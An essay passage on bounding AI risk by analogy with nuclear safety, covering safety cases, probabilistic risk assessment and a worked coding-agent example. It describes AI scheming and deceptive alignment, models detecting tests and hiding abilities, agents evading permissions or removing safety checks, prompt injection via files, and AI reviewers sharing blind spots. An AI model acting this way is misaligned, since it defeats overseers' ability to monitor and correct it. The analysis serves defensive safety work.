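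Broader comparisons between AI and nuclear technology are common. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, many of them about arms races, secrecy and treaties. She argues that the comparison is useful even where it fails, because we learn something by finding out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

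A regulator could choose a bounding set for AI by starting from hazards, estimates of risk, or a decision about how much risk to accept.

### Starting from hazards

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) suggests that AI companies and governments could use them too.

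A good safety case depends on a hazard analysis. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe how safety engineers usually carry one out:

1. Define the system and where people will use it.
2. Identify the hazards (potential sources of harm) and the events that could cause harm.
3. Assess how likely and how severe the harm would be.
4. Eliminate each hazard if possible, and otherwise make the harm less likely or less severe.
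5. Decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and record who accepted it.
6. Set out the argument and evidence, and keep revising them until the system is retired.

They apply this to a model that could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The hazard comes from relevant facts in the training data, which is too large to clean completely. The developer therefore uses human feedback to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. This is imperfect, so the developer also trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Somebody must then accept the remaining risk, including a side effect of the human feedback, which can make a model more inclined to flatter its users.

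Their second example is *deceptive alignment*, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims but has different ones. They concede that this hazard is less well defined. The safety case has to cover controls during development, at release and afterwards. As an example of risk reduction, they cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which reported cutting the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. The remaining scheming would count as residual risk. However, these rates were measured in tests, so a regulator can't tell from them how often the model would scheme in use.

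Feakins and colleagues criticise most existing frontier AI safety cases for concentrating on the decision to release a finished model. The developer tests the model, finds no dangerous behaviour and concludes it is safe. Aircraft makers run tests too, but an aircraft is safe to fly mainly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development. A safety case for AI should likewise cover earlier choices, such as which data to leave out of training. OpenAI's September 2026 proposal of safety cases before frontier training runs would at least move the safety argument to an earlier stage.

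Hazard analysis can supply candidates for a bounding set, but it has no agreed rule for which to include. Feakins and colleagues ask, for example, whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when it could cause billions of dollars of damage. Analysts could group hazards by effect, as they do for reactors, but they would still need to decide which effects matter.

### Starting from risk estimates

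*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) proposes a method for estimating risk when there is little history to learn from. The assessor examines the system's capabilities and knowledge, what it can connect to, and which people or institutions it could affect. For each item, the assessor looks for possible harms and traces the steps that could lead to them. The assessor then assigns each pathway a rough band for likelihood and another for severity. A workbook combines the results into a report card, and the assessor records the assumptions behind them.

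One step, called *bottleneck analysis*, resembles the search for a bounding case. The assessor raises one characteristic to the highest plausible level, holds the others fixed and asks which new harms become possible. For instance, the assessor might assume that a model's reasoning improves greatly while its access to other systems stays the same. In a separate step, the assessor looks for interactions, because two moderate abilities may be more dangerous together than one excellent ability alone.

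The search for scenarios has to include harm that a system causes by working well. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) uses a standard engineering definition of failure, in which a system can't perform a required function or can't perform it within specified limits. By this definition, a model that efficiently hacks the wrong company has failed only if somebody specified which companies were off limits. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore look separately for harm from competence and harm from incompetence. They expect competence to cause the larger harms, which are also harder to predict.

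The bands are typically a factor of ten wide, because there is no data to support precise probabilities. Suppose an assessor estimates that an accident has between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, and would kill 10 to 100 people. The expected toll is then between 0.001 and 0.1 deaths a year, a hundredfold range. If the limit were 0.01 deaths a year, the assessor could not say whether the system met it. The method is therefore more useful for identifying which hazards deserve attention than for deciding which fall inside a boundary. This fits its stated purpose, since Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately prefer broad coverage to precision.

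### Starting from the risk that society accepts

A regulator could instead decide first how much risk to tolerate. Bloomfield and Rushby describe this as a social and political question that engineers can't settle alone. The answer varies by technology. For example, they report that the tolerable risk of being killed by a self-driving vehicle has been put at a hundredth of the risk from human drivers.

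Suppose a regulator will tolerate a certain kind of cyberattack no more than once every 10,000 years. Analysts estimate that a model with a particular level of hacking skill would cause one every 10 years if it had no safeguards. When a model reaches that skill level, the developer must add safeguards that make the attack 1,000 times less frequent.

Other industries use *safety integrity levels* in this way. A risk assessment shows how much a safeguard must reduce the risk, which sets the level its designers must reach. Feakins and colleagues see the capability levels in AI companies' frameworks as a possible counterpart. But integrity levels are usually based on industry standards, which frontier AI mostly lacks.

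The companies have also tended to set triggers without stating a risk tolerance. Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five company frameworks dated between 2023 and early 2025 in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. None of the frameworks stated how much residual risk the company would accept or described a process for assigning probabilities to the risks. The companies have since revised several of these documents.

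According to Collman and colleagues, capability triggers have two further weaknesses. First, tests show only the minimum a model can do, so a model may cross a trigger without anyone noticing. Second, different capabilities may lead to the same harm. A model's practical knowledge of biology could help someone engineer a pathogen, but so could its ability to learn new skills quickly or to plan and delegate a long project. A trigger based only on biology would miss those other two abilities.

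### A worked illustration: a coding agent

The following example is invented. A company sells accounting software to 2,000 customers and keeps their 2 million records in a live database. Its coding agent can edit the source code, release updates, use the internet and write to the database, but it can't reach the backups. The company has four safeguards:

- A simple program, the gateway, lets the agent change no more than 1,000 records an hour.
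- An alarm detects unusual changes and stops the agent within half an hour.
- The company backs up the database every hour.
- An employee approves every software update.

The analyst lists initiating events and groups them by effect. The bounding case for each group is the worst action the agent's permissions allow.

| Effect | Examples of initiating events | Bounding case |
|---|---|---|
| Lost or corrupted data | The agent mistakes the live database for a test copy, or follows a malicious instruction hidden in a file | The agent tries to alter or delete every record |
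| Disclosed data | The agent includes customer records in a public error report, or an attacker steals its password | The agent publishes every record |
| Harm to customers' computers | A new version of the model writes faulty code, or the agent removes a safety check to finish a task | The agent releases a destructive update to every customer |

The analyst doesn't have to explain why the agent would do any of this. For its 1962 source term, the AEC similarly assumed a large release without predicting how much fuel would melt in a particular reactor.

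Suppose the acceptance limit for lost data is that no customer may permanently lose more than two hours of work. The analyst also assumes that one safeguard fails, and has to find the safeguard failure that would do the most damage.

If the gateway fails, the agent could destroy the whole database in minutes. The alarm stops the agent within half an hour, and the company restores a backup made at most an hour before the damage began. Customers lose no more than an hour and a half of work, so the design passes.

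If the alarm fails, the gateway still limits the agent to 1,000 records an hour. But if the damage begins at 5 p.m. and nobody notices until 9 a.m., 16,000 records are wrong, and the last clean backup may be 17 hours old. The design fails because the company must either restore that backup and lose all the work done since, or keep the wrong records.

The slow loss is therefore worse than the sudden destruction of the database, so an analyst who studied only the sudden destruction would miss the worse case. Similarly, a small pipe break can be harder for some emergency pumps to handle than a large one.

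The company can fix the problem by logging every change in a place the agent can't write to, so staff can reverse the agent's changes one by one. The analyst then has to repeat the check on the new design. If the alarm fails, staff use the log to correct the 16,000 records. If the log fails, the alarm limits the loss to an hour and a half. If a backup is missing, staff use the log to reverse the roughly 500 changes that the gateway allowed before the alarm stopped the agent.

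Disclosure needs a different solution, because published records can't be taken back. The company could block the agent's internet connection, but if that single safeguard failed, the agent could still publish everything. Letting the agent open only one customer's records at a time would reduce the bounding case from 2,000 customers to one, provided a separate system chose the customer.

To guard against harmful updates, the company could send every update to 20 customers first and wait a day before releasing it to the rest. A harmful update approved by mistake would then reach only 1% of customers, as long as the damage showed within the day.

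Even after these changes, much remains outside the analysis:

- Two safeguards could fail together.
- The agent could have access nobody knows about, for example through a password left in the source code.
- It could mislead an employee into doing something it can't do itself.
- Many small changes, each apparently harmless, could add up to a serious fault.
- Agents at many companies could make the same mistake at once.

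### Is there a largest pipe?

In the example, permissions limit how severe a failure can be, as the diameter of the largest pipe does for a reactor. This works only if the software enforcing the permissions is sound and staff have set it up correctly. Unlike a pipe's diameter, permissions can change through a configuration error, and an AI system may search for ways around them. In the incidents of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both wrongly expected test arrangements to keep their models away from outside systems.

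An isolated network can give a firmer bound, especially if it has no physical connection to anything else. But people still carry results out of it and act on them. If a model designs a drug on an isolated computer, the isolation does not make the drug safe.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest building the bound into the design by defining a region of safe operation and enforcing it with a *guard*, a relatively simple system outside the one it checks. Reactor protection systems work this way. They monitor a few quantities, such as pressure, temperature and flow, and don't need a detailed model of the core. The gateway in the example is also a guard, because it counts changes and doesn't need a model of how the agent works.

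A guard is most useful when checking a result is easier than producing it. Counting altered records is easy, for example, but finding a subtle flaw in 10,000 lines of new code may be almost as hard as writing them. Permissions and guards can therefore limit how much an agent does more reliably than they can limit the consequences of its work.

A standard list would also be harder to write for AI than for water-cooled reactors. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) notes that reactors and their accidents follow a limited number of patterns, whereas frontier AI has many possible designs and failure modes. It recommends learning from the nuclear industry's principles without copying its measures directly. Separate lists for coding agents, laboratory robots and customer service systems would probably be more practical than one list for all AI.

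### What data exist for AI?

Reactor analysts have failure rates for pumps and valves, but Wisakanto and colleagues explain why such figures are hard to get for AI. Engineers can't divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and a new release or further training can change how it behaves. The system may also fail in ways nobody included in the analysis. Records of past models may be a poor guide to a more capable one.

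AI systems are easier to test than reactors in one respect, because developers can run many trials quickly. By the rule used earlier for reactor accidents, 30,000 independent tasks without a failure would put the upper 95% confidence bound on the failure rate at 1 in 10,000 tasks. A large AI developer might run that many short tasks in days.

The result holds only for the same model, with the same tools, doing the same kinds of task. It provides little evidence of how the system would withstand an attacker who keeps trying until something works. Testing alone also can't practically demonstrate very low failure rates. Bloomfield and Rushby give one failure in a billion hours as an example of what extreme risks may require. Demonstrating that rate would take about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or 100,000 copies of the system running for more than three years. The developer would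 almost certainly have replaced the model by then.

A bounding case avoids part of this problem, because the analyst in the coding example did not need to estimate how often the agent would try to destroy the database. But the company still needs some evidence that its safeguards work, and the single-failure assumption is reasonable only if two simultaneous failures are much rarer than one.

### Safeguards with the same blind spots

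Companies increasingly use one AI model to check the work of another. Suppose two models review each change an agent makes, and each misses 1% of the dangerous ones. If their mistakes are independent, they both miss one in 10,000 dangerous changes. If a tenth of each model's mistakes come from a blind spot they share, they both miss about one in 900.

The reviewers could plausibly share blind spots if they learned from similar data or if one is a modified copy of the other. The agent may share them too, and could then be most likely to make the mistakes its reviewers miss. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend different, independently developed systems, but warn that engineers can't assume such systems fail independently. Diversity almost certainly helps, but the size of the benefit is hard to calculate.

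A cautious bounding analysis would count all safeguards based on related models as one. The single failure assumed in the analysis would then disable all of them, and the company would have to meet its limit with the remaining safeguards, such as backups, permissions and people.

### A system that recognises the test

Unlike a valve, a capable AI model might behave differently when it is being tested. Wisakanto and colleagues note that testers increasingly struggle with models that can detect a test and adapt to it, and Collman and colleagues expect highly capable models to be able to hide their abilities. A good result may therefore show only how the model behaves in situations that look like tests.

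There is a strong case for basing the analysis on the model's permissions and assuming it takes the worst action they allow, because the conclusion then doesn't depend on how well the model behaved in testing. The same reasoning favours simple safeguards, which engineers can test without relying on the model's cooperation. But the conclusion again depends on how a model behaves in testing if the safeguard is itself a capable model, or if the analyst uses test results to argue that the worst action is beyond the model's ability.

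### The objection that nothing bounds the outcome

Collman, Rogero and Brewer raise the strongest objection to this approach. They write in a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group, but give their own views. They argue that in most engineering projects, people can estimate the worst that could happen. A bridge collapse, for example, won't kill a billion people. But developers of frontier AI don't know the limits they are working within, and some say the worst outcome could be human extinction.

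A list of scenarios can include only the dangers its writers foresee, while a system that surpasses humans may do things nobody could have foreseen. Omissions also matter more than they would for a reactor. Unlike an earthquake, a capable system working against its safeguards might look for their weakest point, so covering 99% of the possible routes around them could give very little protection. Collman and colleagues conclude that for superintelligence, addressing almost all catastrophic threats would still mean losing.

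One reply is to bound the deployment rather than the model. Nobody needs to know everything the coding agent could do if it can reach only one customer's records and staff can use an independent log to reverse its changes. This argument is convincing for a modest system in a well-understood setting. It is much weaker for a model that can find flaws in the software confining it, and it hardly applies to a general model that millions of people use for different purposes. Training and internal testing would also need bounds.

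Analysts may also draw the boundary where the analysis is easiest. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that the writers of a safety case may choose a narrower context than the one in which people will use the system. Leaving out the software updates would make the coding agent look safer without reducing the danger to customers' computers.

Another reply is to require the analysis even though it will be incomplete. Nuclear regulators have never been able to prove that their lists contained every accident, but searching for accidents still made plants safer. Collman and colleagues partly agree, and want companies to publish estimates of the total risk, the reliability of their safeguards and the residual risk they accept, even if some of the numbers are guesses. Joe Rogero co-wrote both their paper and the proposal for probabilistic risk assessment, so the objection doesn't rule out trying to measure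 the risk.

A long document may make a guess look like a proven result. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that merely confirm a decision somebody has already made. An incomplete analysis does harm if a company mistakes it for a complete one, but it is useful if it leads the company to add a log or remove a permission.

A strict response is to withhold permission wherever the developer can't show a bound. Collman and colleagues would go further and halt any approach whose estimated risk exceeds its expected benefits. That comparison is hard for a regulator to make when the harm is effectively infinite because, as Feakins and colleagues point out, even a negligible probability then makes the risk infinite.

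One proposal is to use the British principle that risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this principle, a company may stop adding safeguards when their cost becomes grossly disproportionate to the improvement. But if the possible loss has no limit, it is hard to see how any cost could be disproportionate. The principle can guide decisions about the coding agent, where the worst loss is known, but it can't by itself justify deploying a system that might end civilisation.

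Withholding permission would be manageable for agents with narrow access, because their owners could reduce that access until they could show a bound. Probably no developer of the most capable general models could pass such a test today. Collman and colleagues would see that as a reason to stop. A regulator who disagreed would have to say what weaker evidence was acceptable and who would bear the risk if it was wrong.
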